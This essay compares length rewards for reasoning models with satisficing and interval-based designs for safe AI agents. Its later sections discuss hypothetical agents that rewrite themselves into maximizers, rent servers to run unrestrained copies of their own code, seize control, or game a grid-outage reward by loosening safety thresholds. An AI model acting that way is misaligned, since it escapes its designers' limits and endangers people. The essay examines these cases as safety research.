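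Items at the edge must also be harmless in combination. When keeping every item near the same edge saves money, their deviations add up. For example, a supplier might save metal by cutting ten rods slightly short, which leaves a larger gap when they are laid end to end. A limit that works for one rod can therefore be too loose for ten, unless the buyer also limits the average deviation of the batch.

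## Exact and maximum length limits for reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. More working helps with hard problems, but every token takes time and money, so developers often train these models to keep to a token budget. Some penalize any deviation from the budget, while others penalize only going over it. Researchers have trained the same model both ways, which is the closest current AI training comes to a direct comparison of a continuous penalty and a limit.

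### L1's two rewards

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, began with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that already reasoned well about maths. To each training problem they added an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random from 100 to 4,000. Their exact version, L1-Exact, has the reward

C − α|T − n|,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the requested number of tokens and n is the number the model used. With α = 0.0003, a miss of 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3, as much as a fall of 30 percentage points in the chance of being right.

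The maximum version, L1-Max, is for users who care only about a ceiling. Its reward is

C × clip(α(T − n) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where clip replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The *L1* paper gives no separate α for this version. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, trained an L1-Max model for comparison with α = 0.01, a value they attribute to L1. The reward for a correct answer then falls from 1 to 0 over 100 tokens, centred on the budget.

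The table shows what a correct answer earns when the budget is 2,000 tokens. The last column shows L1-Max with the exact version's α.

| Tokens used | L1-Exact | L1-Max, α = 0.01 | L1-Max, α = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1,950 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.515 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2,050 | 0.985 | 0 | 0.485 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2 |

With α = 0.01, L1-Max is close to a hard cutoff. Full reward starts 50 tokens below the budget, so the offset of 0.5 works like a guard band. With α = 0.0003, the reward would fall gradually over about 3,300 tokens, and the model could keep earning more by shortening its answer until it reached 333 tokens, so the reward would act more as continuous pressure toward brevity than as a limit.

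Liu and colleagues print the formula with the sign reversed, as n − T, which would reward the model for exceeding its budget. This must be a mistake, because they describe a penalty for going over budget, and their trained models stayed far below the larger of two budgets.

L1-Exact penalizes a wrong answer for missing the requested length, while L1-Max gives every wrong answer a reward of 0. L1-Max therefore doesn't discourage a model from exceeding the budget on problems it can't solve.

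### Accuracy, length and adherence

Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1-Exact for 700 steps, then trained the same model for another 120 steps to make L1-Max. During those 120 steps, the model still received L1-Exact's reward whenever the prompt asked for an exact length.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared both versions on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first two rows below come from Aggarwal and Welleck, who chose the lengths to match other models' answers. The third row comes from the later comparison.

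| Model and test | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, four maths tests | 41.2% right, 758 tokens | 46.2% right, 720 tokens |
| The same, slightly longer | 41.9% right, 820 tokens | 48.5% right, 866 tokens |
| 7 billion parameters, six tests | 53.7% right, 4,855 tokens | 54.3% right, 4,897 tokens |

The small model scored 5 to 7 points higher with the maximum reward than with the exact one. On the larger model, at much longer lengths, the gap was only 0.6 points. The maximum reward also didn't give the small model a higher score on every test. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths competition held after the model was trained, L1-Exact scored 22.5% and L1-Max 21.5%.

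A maximum limit probably has the advantage because it lets the model use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. L1-Exact has to use the requested number of tokens on every problem, even an easy one. L1-Max often matched or beat it with as few as half the tokens. When Liu and colleagues gave their L1-Max model a limit of 4,096 tokens, it used an average of 875 on MATH500, a fairly easy test, and 1,718 on AIME, a harder one.

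These answers are far shorter than the reward requires. At α = 0.01, answers shorter than 4,046 tokens get no extra reward, yet the model averaged 1,245 tokens across four tests. Perhaps training on small budgets also shortened its answers under large ones. Its accuracy was 51.4%, lower than the 56.9% of the original model, which used about 10,200 tokens.

L1-Exact's average length on maths problems was within about 3% of the request, but this understates the typical error because answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, or about 370 tokens on a request for 2,000. On general-knowledge questions it was 43%, with the largest errors at long budgets, where Aggarwal and Welleck think the extra reasoning was mostly unnecessary.

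L1-Max needs a different test because it misses its target only when it goes over budget. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the version trained by Liu and colleagues averaged 959 tokens overall but 1,303 on AIME, 27% over the limit. It got only 15% of the AIME problems right, so the lack of a penalty on wrong answers may explain the overrun. A user who must never exceed a budget would still need to cut answers off at the limit.

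Cutting off a model's reasoning can make its answers less accurate. An earlier method called s1 stops a model when it reaches its token budget, or inserts the word "Wait" if the model finishes early. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions of L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than s1, partly because s1 often interrupted the reasoning midway.

### Exact training first

NAVER Cloud followed L1's order when it trained *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025). It used the exact penalty for about 300 steps to teach the model to control the length of its reasoning, then the maximum penalty for about 100 steps to shorten that reasoning where possible. It drew budgets from five values between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, and worded every request as a maximum, even during the exact-penalty steps.

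Starting with the exact penalty makes sense because the maximum penalty gives the same score to all answers far over budget. If the budget is 1,024 tokens and every sampled answer runs to 5,000 or more, L1-Max at α = 0.01 scores them all 0, so training can't favour the shorter ones. This is a common problem with rewards that have a sharp cutoff. L1-Exact scores a 5,000-token answer above a 6,000-token one, so the model can learn to shorten its answers until they are close enough to the budget for L1-Max scores to vary with length. Neither L1 nor HyperCLOVA X THINK compared this schedule with one that used the maximum penalty throughout.

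The exact penalty doesn't always teach control either. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used it in *INTELLECT-2* to train a model with 32 billion parameters. They kept α at 0.0003 but chose target lengths from a short list, such as 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn. The model improved at maths and coding, and its length penalty fell, but much more slowly than in trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. By the end of training, it still didn't keep strictly to its budget. The researchers say the runs were too short, and they don't know whether a heavier length penalty would have helped.

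### Limits near the maximum

A length penalty can also be used just to keep answers from being cut off at the generation limit. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applies no penalty to answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly, reaching 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops.

DAPO's reward for correctness is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. After the length penalty, a correct answer earns 1 at 16,000 tokens, 0.5 at 18,432 and 0 at 20,480, so it always scores higher than a wrong answer. L1-Exact doesn't guarantee this. With a budget of 3,700 tokens, a correct answer of 300 tokens earns −0.02, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly 3,700 tokens.

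DAPO started from a standard setup that punished every truncated answer, which could penalize sound reasoning just for being long. Ignoring truncated answers in training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30 to 36. A separate change to the algorithm raised it to 38, and adding the gradual penalty raised it to 41. The last gain is about one problem on a 30-problem exam, and it doesn't show how a gradual penalty compares with an abrupt one, because the system already ignored truncated answers when the gradual penalty was added.

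Liu and colleagues come closer to that comparison. One method cut off answers at 8,192 tokens and treated the truncated ones as wrong. Another let answers run to 16,384 tokens, gave every correct one a reward of 1, and added a bonus of 0.5 if it used no more than 2,048 tokens. Both reduced the average length to about 2,900 tokens, with an accuracy of 55.3% for the cutoff and 57.1% for the bonus. The reward changes abruptly at the limit in both methods, but in the second, a correct answer longer than 2,048 tokens loses only the bonus. For length, then, the size of the penalty may matter more than whether it starts suddenly.

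### Padding to reach a target

An exact length target rewards a model for writing more after it has solved the problem. Suppose L1-Exact is given a target of 3,600 tokens for a problem it can solve in 300. If it stops at 300, its reward is 0.01, but it can raise that to 1 by adding 3,300 tokens of any text that leaves the answer correct.

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) rejects exact length targets because a model can meet them by repeating itself. The report describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next and writes a short rationale before each prediction. Its developers didn't train a version with exact targets, so they didn't test this argument about incentives.

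L1's results on maths suggest that the extra tokens are at least partly useful. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the output length, and words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones. But a model can also repeatedly check an answer that is already correct. To measure this padding, researchers could cut long answers short at various points and see when the model had settled on its final answer.

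### When reasoning disappears

RecGPT-Mobile tested the opposite pressure by training several copies of one model with different rewards and comparing them after the same amount of training. The quality score, out of 100, combines a judging model's assessment with agreement with what shoppers did.

| Reward | Quality | Predictions with visible reasoning | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
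| Quality only | 73.2 | 97.0% | 62 tokens |
| Length penalty on every answer | 64.8 | 0.2% | 0 tokens |
| Penalty above a fixed budget, good answers only | 74.0 | 97.4% | 42 tokens |
| Penalty above a budget set for each input | 75.2 | 97.0% | 24 tokens |
| Final version | 78.6 | 98.5% | 14 tokens |

The penalty on every answer seemed to work at first. Partway through training, quality was 72.8 with a median of 6 tokens of reasoning. Further training removed almost all of the reasoning, and 10.5% of predictions were then invalid. Some were empty, for example, or named products with no basis in the shopper's history. The judge scored the predictions higher for expression than under the quality-only reward, but its scores for relevance and logic fell by about half.

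A penalty that rises with every token is a continuous penalty with a target of zero. That target was wrong here because predictions were worse without reasoning. The third reward corrected this by penalizing length only when an answer passed a quality check and exceeded the budget. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes the quality check as the essential safeguard, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the penalty-free zone within the budget. Training a fourth copy with only one of these two features would have separated them.

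The final version multiplies quality by a factor that shrinks as the reasoning exceeds its budget. This can still rank a worse answer above a better one. An answer of quality 0.9 that runs long and keeps 70% of its value earns 0.63, less than a shorter answer of quality 0.7 would earn. The developers therefore added a check that weakens the length penalty when it would reverse a clear difference in quality. They also used the same judging model in training and in the final comparison, so some of the gain could come from the trained model learning what that judge scores highly.

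### Limits that move

The developers set the per-input budget in the fourth row using the model's own answers for each shopper. They take the lengths of the answers that passed the quality check and set the budget toward the short end of that range, but never below a fixed minimum. Hard cases get larger budgets because the model needs more reasoning to pass.

The stepwise method of Li and colleagues, called SWAP, sets its limit in a similar way. The model answers each maths problem several times, and the limit is the median length of the correct answers. An answer at or below the median incurs no length penalty. A longer one incurs

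λ × (length − median)/median,

where λ sets the overall strength. If no answer is correct, the limit is the length of the longest one, so nothing is penalized.

SWAP then divides the penalty among the steps of the answer. After each step, it measures the probability the model assigns to the correct final answer. It puts most of the penalty on steps that don't raise this probability and little on steps that raise it a lot. This removes an objection to ordinary length penalties, which penalize the step that solves the problem as much as the fifth recheck of that step.

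SWAP cut the average length on the 7-billion-parameter model from 11,733 tokens to 5,872, and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%. Both versions of L1 were less accurate than the original model, though they used about 1,000 fewer tokens than SWAP. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty-free zone, because SWAP also differs from L1 in how it sets the limit and where it applies the penalty.

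A median is an unusual edge for a tolerance band because it moves as the model learns. Suppose three correct answers have lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The median is 2,000, so only the longest answer is penalized. If training shortens that answer to 1,800 tokens, the median becomes 1,800, and the 2,000-token answer now incurs a penalty although it hasn't changed. Because no length is permanently within the band, the pressure to shorten continues until shorter answers start to be wrong and no longer count toward the median.

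### Why a ceiling is enough for length

These methods don't need a lower limit on length because the reward for correctness already discourages answers that are too short. A short answer does harm only when the model has left out reasoning it needed, and then that reward falls. Where nothing checked quality before applying the length penalty, as in the second RecGPT-Mobile reward, the model stopped reasoning.

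Unlike reasoning length, a valve setting or a room temperature can do harm simply by being too low. The same is true of some requested lengths, such as a script for a 60-second advertisement, which has to fill the time. No test of correctness would detect that the script was 20 seconds short. The success of maximum limits for reasoning doesn't show whether such a script should have a tolerance band of a few seconds or a penalty for every second of deviation.

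L1's two versions can't answer this either, since they differ in too many ways. L1-Max drops the penalty for short answers, multiplies where L1-Exact subtracts, probably has a much steeper slope, and had extra training. A cleaner experiment would change only the width of the band, w, in

C − α × max(0, |T − n| − w).

Setting w = 0 gives L1-Exact, while w = 100 gives a dead-zone penalty, which is zero for misses of up to 100 tokens in either direction.

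There is some reason to expect a difference, because L1 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, which rescales the rewards within each group of answers. If three correct answers miss the target by 0, 10 and 20 tokens, L1-Exact's rescaled rewards are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as for misses of 0, 1,000 and 2,000. Training therefore penalizes trivial misses as strongly as serious ones. With a tolerance band of w = 100, the three small misses would all earn 1, and the group's rewards would not change the model.

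Aggarwal and Welleck also found signs that more precise length control may reduce accuracy. They trained L1-Exact for another 500 steps, which cut its root-mean-square length error on maths problems from 18% to 10%, or from about 370 tokens to 200 on a request for 2,000. Accuracy at long budgets fell slightly, which they attribute to the model having less freedom to think longer about hard problems. Whether the extra precision was worth the lost accuracy depends on whether users who request 2,000 tokens mind getting 2,300.

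## Whether a capable agent stops at good enough

An agent with far greater resources than L1-Exact could pursue precision well beyond what anyone needs. One proposed safeguard is to build agents that stop once a result is good enough. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, a term that now covers several designs that behave very differently.

In an early essay, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes two designs for an agent that aims for good enough. Suppose an agent gets one unit of utility per paperclip, and nine units are enough. A designer could cap the utility at nine and have the agent maximize expected capped utility. Armstrong considers this agent a maximizer with a bounded utility function. The designer could instead leave the utility uncapped and have the agent accept any plan with an expected utility of at least nine, which is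 what Armstrong means by a satisficer. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong described another design that keeps expected utility between a lower and an upper limit.

The table shows how a capped maximizer, a threshold agent and an interval agent would treat four plans. The interval runs from 9 to 11.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected capped utility | Threshold agent | Interval agent |
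|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | accepts | accepts |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | accepts | accepts |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 million, otherwise none | 10 | almost 0 | accepts | accepts |
| A million for certain | 1,000,000 | 9 | accepts | rejects |

The capped maximizer would choose either nine paperclips or a million, since both have the highest capped utility. Only the interval agent rejects the million. The capped maximizer would never choose the long shot, which the other two agents accept because they consider only the average. A commenter on Armstrong's essay raised this problem with even longer odds.

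### There is always more certainty to gain

A capped maximizer can almost always become a little surer of getting its nine units of utility. Armstrong's example is an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it has made. The agent may also make spares. If each paperclip has a 10% chance of being defective, an agent that makes nine has only a 39% chance of getting nine good ones. If it makes 20, its chance of falling short is about six in a hundred million, and each extra paperclip lowers that chance further. An upper limit on the number of paperclips would remove the reason to make endless spares but not the reason to keep counting.

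A tolerance band and a continuous penalty both give a maximizer a reason to seek more precision, but the strength of that reason differs greatly. Suppose the limits are 10 units either side of the target, quadratic loss is A at each limit, and goalpost loss is A for any result outside them. If errors are normal and centred on the target, with standard deviation σ, the average quadratic loss is Aσ²/100 and the average goalpost loss is A times the share of results outside the limits. The table shows how much the agent gains from each reduction in σ.

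| Reduction in σ | Gain under quadratic loss | Gain under goalpost loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 to 2.5 | 0.049A | 0.0026A | 18 |
| 2.5 to 2 | 0.023A | 0.00006A | 360 |
| 2 to 1.67 | 0.012A | 0.0000006A | 21,000 |

Neither gain reaches zero while σ is above zero. Under goalpost loss, an agent would have no reason to seek further precision if errors could never exceed 10 units, but a real agent can't rule out a larger error caused by a broken sensor or a thief.

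The difference matters when precision has a cost. Suppose σ can take the values 10/3, 10/4, 10/5 and so on, and each step down costs 0.0001A. An agent with goalpost loss stops at 2.5, while one with quadratic loss continues to about 0.37. A tolerance band can make an agent stop much sooner, provided the agent itself bears the cost of continuing.

Another commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested that a satisficer might not try to take over the world, because trying would provoke opposition and might fail. An agent that needs nine paperclips may find that asking is the surest way to get them. This protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable, because taking control becomes less likely to fail, while people might still refuse a request or interfere later.

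### The tireless helper

A penalty on effort works only if the agent can't hand the effort to something else. A commenter on Pihlakas's 2025 proposal for homeostatic agents raised this objection by imagining an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. The AI won't build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work. But it can rent a server and run a copy of its own code without the part that makes it lazy. The copy then works without rest to raise the chance of success from 99.99% to 99.9999% and beyond.

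The agent with goalpost loss stopped at a standard deviation of 2.5, where its remaining expected loss is about 0.00006A. It gains by building a helper if the penalty for building one is smaller than that and the helper can remove nearly all the remaining loss without its work counting as the agent's own effort. The agent with quadratic loss stopped later but still has an expected loss of about 0.0014A, so it would accept a penalty about 22 times as large. A tolerance band therefore reduces the incentive to build a helper, but an agent with either loss would still build one if the penalty were small enough.

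One of Pihlakas's several replies is that a request for 100 paperclips is usually a request to produce them, not to keep 100 in a bin forever. Customers may be expected to take them away, so the agent has no reason to guard the bin afterwards. This is a good answer to the fortress scenario, and it suggests that designers should give objectives an end date. Until the handover, though, the agent can still gain by making more certain that the count is right.

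Pihlakas also argues that using a helper burdens the main agent, because the agent is responsible for whatever the helper does and the law would hold somebody accountable. But this restrains the agent only if its objective includes that responsibility. A designer could penalize the agent for all the resources used as a result of its decisions, including those its helper uses. The penalty would then apply to effects rather than effort, and the designer would have to specify which effects count.

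The main reply is that an agent should have many goals and its helper should respect all of them. If the fortress used steel that people needed for something else, an agent with a goal for the steel supply would have a reason to stop building. The reader had anticipated part of this reply, noting that an agent with several goals doesn't have to choose between them if it can eat lunch while its helper builds the fortress. It has to choose only if pursuing one goal sets back another, and competition for the agent's own time isn't enough.

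Commenters on Armstrong's essay had a similar disagreement. One argued that an agent with several thresholds can't safely maximize one quantity, because doing so could ruin its chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong answered that a designer can combine the thresholds into one. If the agent needs at least N₁ of U₁ and N₂ of U₂, it can take the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ and require the expected value of that to be above zero. This is slightly stricter than setting a separate threshold on each average. The arguments about single thresholds then apply. The commenter replied that people care about hundreds or thousands of things, and that the more of them an objective includes, the harder it is to satisfy the objective while wrecking something it leaves out. That is plausible, but nobody in either discussion showed how many goals would be enough.

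The copy in the reader's example has the same goals as the original and lacks only its laziness. Pihlakas's reply therefore works to the extent that the goals themselves restrain the agent. If only laziness restrained the original, nothing would restrain the copy. Pihlakas accepts that homeostasis isn't sufficient for safety and presents it as one of several properties a safe agent needs.

### An agent that accepts any sufficient plan

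A satisficer has no reason to keep counting its paperclips, because it stops when a plan is good enough. Armstrong objects that turning itself into a maximizer may be an easy way to reach the threshold. A maximizer of U produces at least as much expected U as a satisficer in the same position, unless other agents punish it for being a maximizer. If the detailed plan for reaching the threshold is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, the satisficer can rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the planning until afterward.

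A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. Sally knows that she would accept the nine because nine is enough, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the nine and take the ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

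Sally has this problem because she judges each offer separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the first offer. She would then act like a maximizer on this show without becoming one, since only the best strategy reaches nine. With a threshold of 8.5, she could accept the first offer and have no reason to change. So a threshold close to the best achievable result makes a satisficer behave much like a maximizer, while a lower one leaves it more choice.

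Another commenter asked why an agent that is already above its threshold would want to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would satisfy the threshold, while staying the same might not. This is a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests. A threshold agent has a reason to become a maximizer only if its usual way of deciding falls short of the threshold. Otherwise, becoming a maximizer is one of many acceptable options.

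Armstrong later decided that the real problem was the range of acceptable options. Suppose a threshold agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can reach it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could also send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, and its threshold gives it no reason to prefer either plan. Its choice depends on details of its design, such as which plans it considers first. People who satisfice usually consider ordinary plans first, as Jay Rosenberg did when he looked at houses that were for sale, but a designer can't assume that a machine will do the same.

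Requiring the agent to stay above the threshold in future doesn't determine what it will do either. Armstrong pointed out that such an agent might blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because without new information it would never have to lower its estimate of how well things will go.

### Keeping the average inside an interval

Armstrong's interval agent, which he named a doubly bounded satisficer, has no direct reason to become a maximizer of U, because that could push expected utility above the interval's upper limit. It also has no reason to become a minimizer. But if it knows exactly what each plan will achieve, it can turn itself into a maximizer of a different utility, which is 1 when U is inside the interval and 0 otherwise. If the new agent later faces any uncertainty, it will seek ever more certainty, like the capped maximizer.

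Uncertainty makes the interval agent's behaviour stranger. Armstrong imagines it seeing two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receiving whichever it chooses. If its interval is a narrow one around 1/2, it can choose at random. If the interval is around 2/3, it has to take the larger number nearly every time, so it acts like a maximizer. For intervals in between, it might take the larger number when both are above 1/2 and choose at random otherwise. This rule averages 25/48, not the 19/48 Armstrong gives, because the larger of two random numbers between 1/2 and 1 averages 5/6. The correction doesn't affect Armstrong's point that no natural utility function would lead an agent to follow such a rule.

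Armstrong doesn't claim this agent is useful as it stands. Like the threshold agent, it has no rule for choosing among acceptable plans, and some of those plans are terrible. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives the example of an agent that must restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. If only the expected temperature matters, the agent could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the expected temperature equals the target.

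### Passing a target range forward

SatisfIA aims for moderate actions along the way while still guaranteeing the average. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for this. The designer chooses one or more quantities to measure and specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, called the aspiration set. With one quantity, this set is an interval, as in Armstrong's design.

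SatisfIA illustrates the method with an agent that shops for apples. It can walk to the market, which always gets it there before closing time, or take public transport, which does so with a probability of 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. It can also stay at home and get none. Suppose its task is to bring home an average of 4 to 5 apples.

The agent first works backwards to find which averages are feasible. From the market, it can achieve any average from 3 to 6 by choosing between one pack and two with suitable probabilities. Walking therefore has the same range, while public transport has a range of 2 to 4 because the agent comes home with nothing on a third of those trips.

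The agent's target of 4 to 5 apples fits inside the range for walking, so the agent can walk and keep the same target when it arrives. If it then buys one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs otherwise, it averages 4 apples, which meets the target.

Suppose some other consideration favours public transport. Its feasible range only goes up to 4, so the algorithm has to lower the target for those trips. If the targets keep their full width, 3 to 4 for transport and 4 to 5 for walking, any use of transport could bring the overall average below 4, so the agent would always walk. If the algorithm first halves the width of each target, transport gets 3.5 to 4 and walking gets 4.25 to 4.75. The agent can then take public transport a third of the time and keep the overall average between 4 and 4.5.

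When the agent takes public transport and reaches the market, it has to buy more to make up for failed trips. The algorithm keeps the middle of the target at the same relative position when it moves from public transport's feasible range (2 to 4) to the market's (3 to 6). The middle of the old target, 3.5 to 4, is 87.5% of the way from 2 to 4, so the middle of the new target is 87.5% of the way from 3 to 6, or about 5.6. The agent therefore aims for an average of about 5.4 to 5.9 apples, which usually means buying two packs.

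Narrow targets give the agent more freedom in its current choice but less later, so the designer has to decide how quickly to shrink them. As long as each target stays inside the feasible range for the next step, the agent can always continue. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the original target was feasible, the final average is guaranteed to be acceptable.

With several quantities, the feasible ranges become many-sided shapes that are hard to calculate, so Dima and colleagues use a simpler shape inside each one. For two quantities, they choose three reference plans whose expected results form the corners of a triangle. The agent can reach any point in the triangle by mixing the three plans. In general, d quantities require d + 1 plans. The guarantee still holds, but the agent may miss some options outside the simpler shape.

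Additional quantities can also prevent the swing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, provided the designer thinks of the ice age in advance. If one quantity is 1 when an ice age happens and 0 otherwise, the aspiration set can require the right average temperature and cap the probability of an ice age at a very low level.

### What to do with the freedom left over

Usually only one plan, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximizes an objective, while many plans keep an average inside an interval. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to choose safer actions, which gives their agent the rule that Armstrong's designs lack. Their suggested criteria include keeping the total's variance low and staying close to a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks, as measured by KL divergence. They also suggest avoiding situations with high "disordering potential",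 where the agent could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos.

Simple criteria for discouraging extreme actions can fail badly. SatisfIA describes an agent that has to end the week with 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If the designer tells it to keep its remaining target near the middle of what is feasible, it harvests six apples on each of the first two days. If the designer tells it to keep each day's harvest moderate instead, it does nothing for four days and then has to harvest six on each of the last two. With the two criteria added together, it still harvests six on the first day. All three approaches fail because they look only one step ahead.

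Even a far-sighted criterion is likely to leave something out. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent choose at random, with each action's probability proportional to e^(−βg), where g combines the safety penalties and β sets how strongly they count. They don't want it to always choose the action that scores best on safety, because that would bring back maximization of a flawed measure. They reason that a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way, which holds when harmful actions are rare. But even if only one plan in a thousand is disastrous, an agent that chooses a million times will probably pick many disastrous plans unless its safety criteria penalize them.

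SatisfIA also prefers an interval to an exact target for the average. Hitting a value exactly requires a very precise plan, and precise plans may be unusual in dangerous ways. An interval leaves the agent room to choose a safer option, as in the chemical plant. The project considers penalizing the squared distance from the target instead, but this would give up the guarantee that the average is acceptable.

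The basic guarantee covers only the average. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. If it keeps its aspirations in the middle of the feasible range, it tosses a coin each day and ends up with zero or two apples half the time. For this reason, low variance is one of the additional safety criteria.

The algorithm also needs a correct model of the world with a finite number of situations, none of which can recur. Dima and colleagues think an agent could learn the necessary values instead, and report promising early experiments with a single quantity. SatisfIA also assumes that engineers write the decision rule, which excludes agents that are a single large neural network trained to act. The project leaves aside the possibility that its agent might cause another agent to maximize. For example, renting a server and starting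 a helper could have acceptable average results, and only the safety criteria would count against it.

### The case for limiting capability

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. The designer's true preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximizes a proxy. In their example, an agent runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

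Their main theorem concerns how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain to be safe. They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts without any knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that understands the world and maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange everything. A catastrophe is a result worse than some threshold V, which lies between the two. The theorem says that to avoid one, the proxy must contain at least

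D/p bits of information.

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is most attainable overall if it tried. D is the KL divergence between a coin that comes up heads with probability V and one that comes up heads with probability q, where q is roughly the true value an agent achieves by maximizing an arbitrary reward.

The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer needs a list long enough to include one it can reach. If V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion choices if this were the only source of information. If p were one in a thousand, 4,000 bits would satisfy the bound. Marklund and colleagues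 expect the requirement to be far larger than either figure, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

These estimates depend on how well preferences generalize. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets the designer judge whole groups of similar outcomes, and p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because in a predictable world the outcomes in a group may all be attainable or all unattainable together. But if a designer could describe one broad group of safe outcomes that is nearly always attainable, such as leaving most things as they are, p would be close to 1 and the bound would be only a few bits. The theorem would then no longer show that the objective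 is unsafe, though it still could be.

The theorem covers a maximizer whose reward has a tolerance band. The reward can be any function of outcomes with a best value, a next-best value and so on, and it may give many outcomes the same score. Goalpost loss qualifies. The dead-zone penalty and quadratic loss also qualify if the agent measures outcomes in steps of some minimum size. Rewarding the grid agent equally for anything up to five outages a year would not exempt it, since loosening the safety thresholds could still make it more certain of staying within that limit. Quadratic loss around a target of 100 paperclips doesn't exempt an agent either, because countless worlds contain exactly 100 paperclips. The theorem depends on how much information the objective contains about the designer's preferences, and a simple band or target contains very little.

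The theorem doesn't cover Armstrong's threshold and interval agents, or the agents that Dima and colleagues design, because these agents don't maximize an expected reward. It also doesn't cover an agent that chooses among plans tied for the highest reward by staying close to ordinary human behaviour. Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent breaks such ties by a list fixed in advance, which can't take safety into account. But if the agent always picks the tied plan with the best safety score, and that score depends only on outcomes, the designer could combine the goal and the score into one reward with a tiny weight on safety. The theorem would then apply to the combined reward.

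For agents that do maximize, Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting capability. They model a limited agent as balancing the proxy reward against the KL divergence from harmless, uninformed behaviour, much as trainers do with language models. They prove that however little information the designer can provide, some proxy optimized at some strength will do better than the uninformed behaviour. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires that some of the plans that look equally promising without the designer's information turn out better than others. The proof uses a proxy that is a very noisy copy of the true reward, so it doesn't show that every simple objective becomes useful when the agent is weak enough. It also doesn't establish how strong the optimization can safely be.

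Limiting capability also limits what the agent can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the agent works. The agent could ask people about outcomes it is unsure of, and people could correct it when they see what it does. Their theorem assumes an objective fixed before the agent learns about its environment, so it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps learning what people want.
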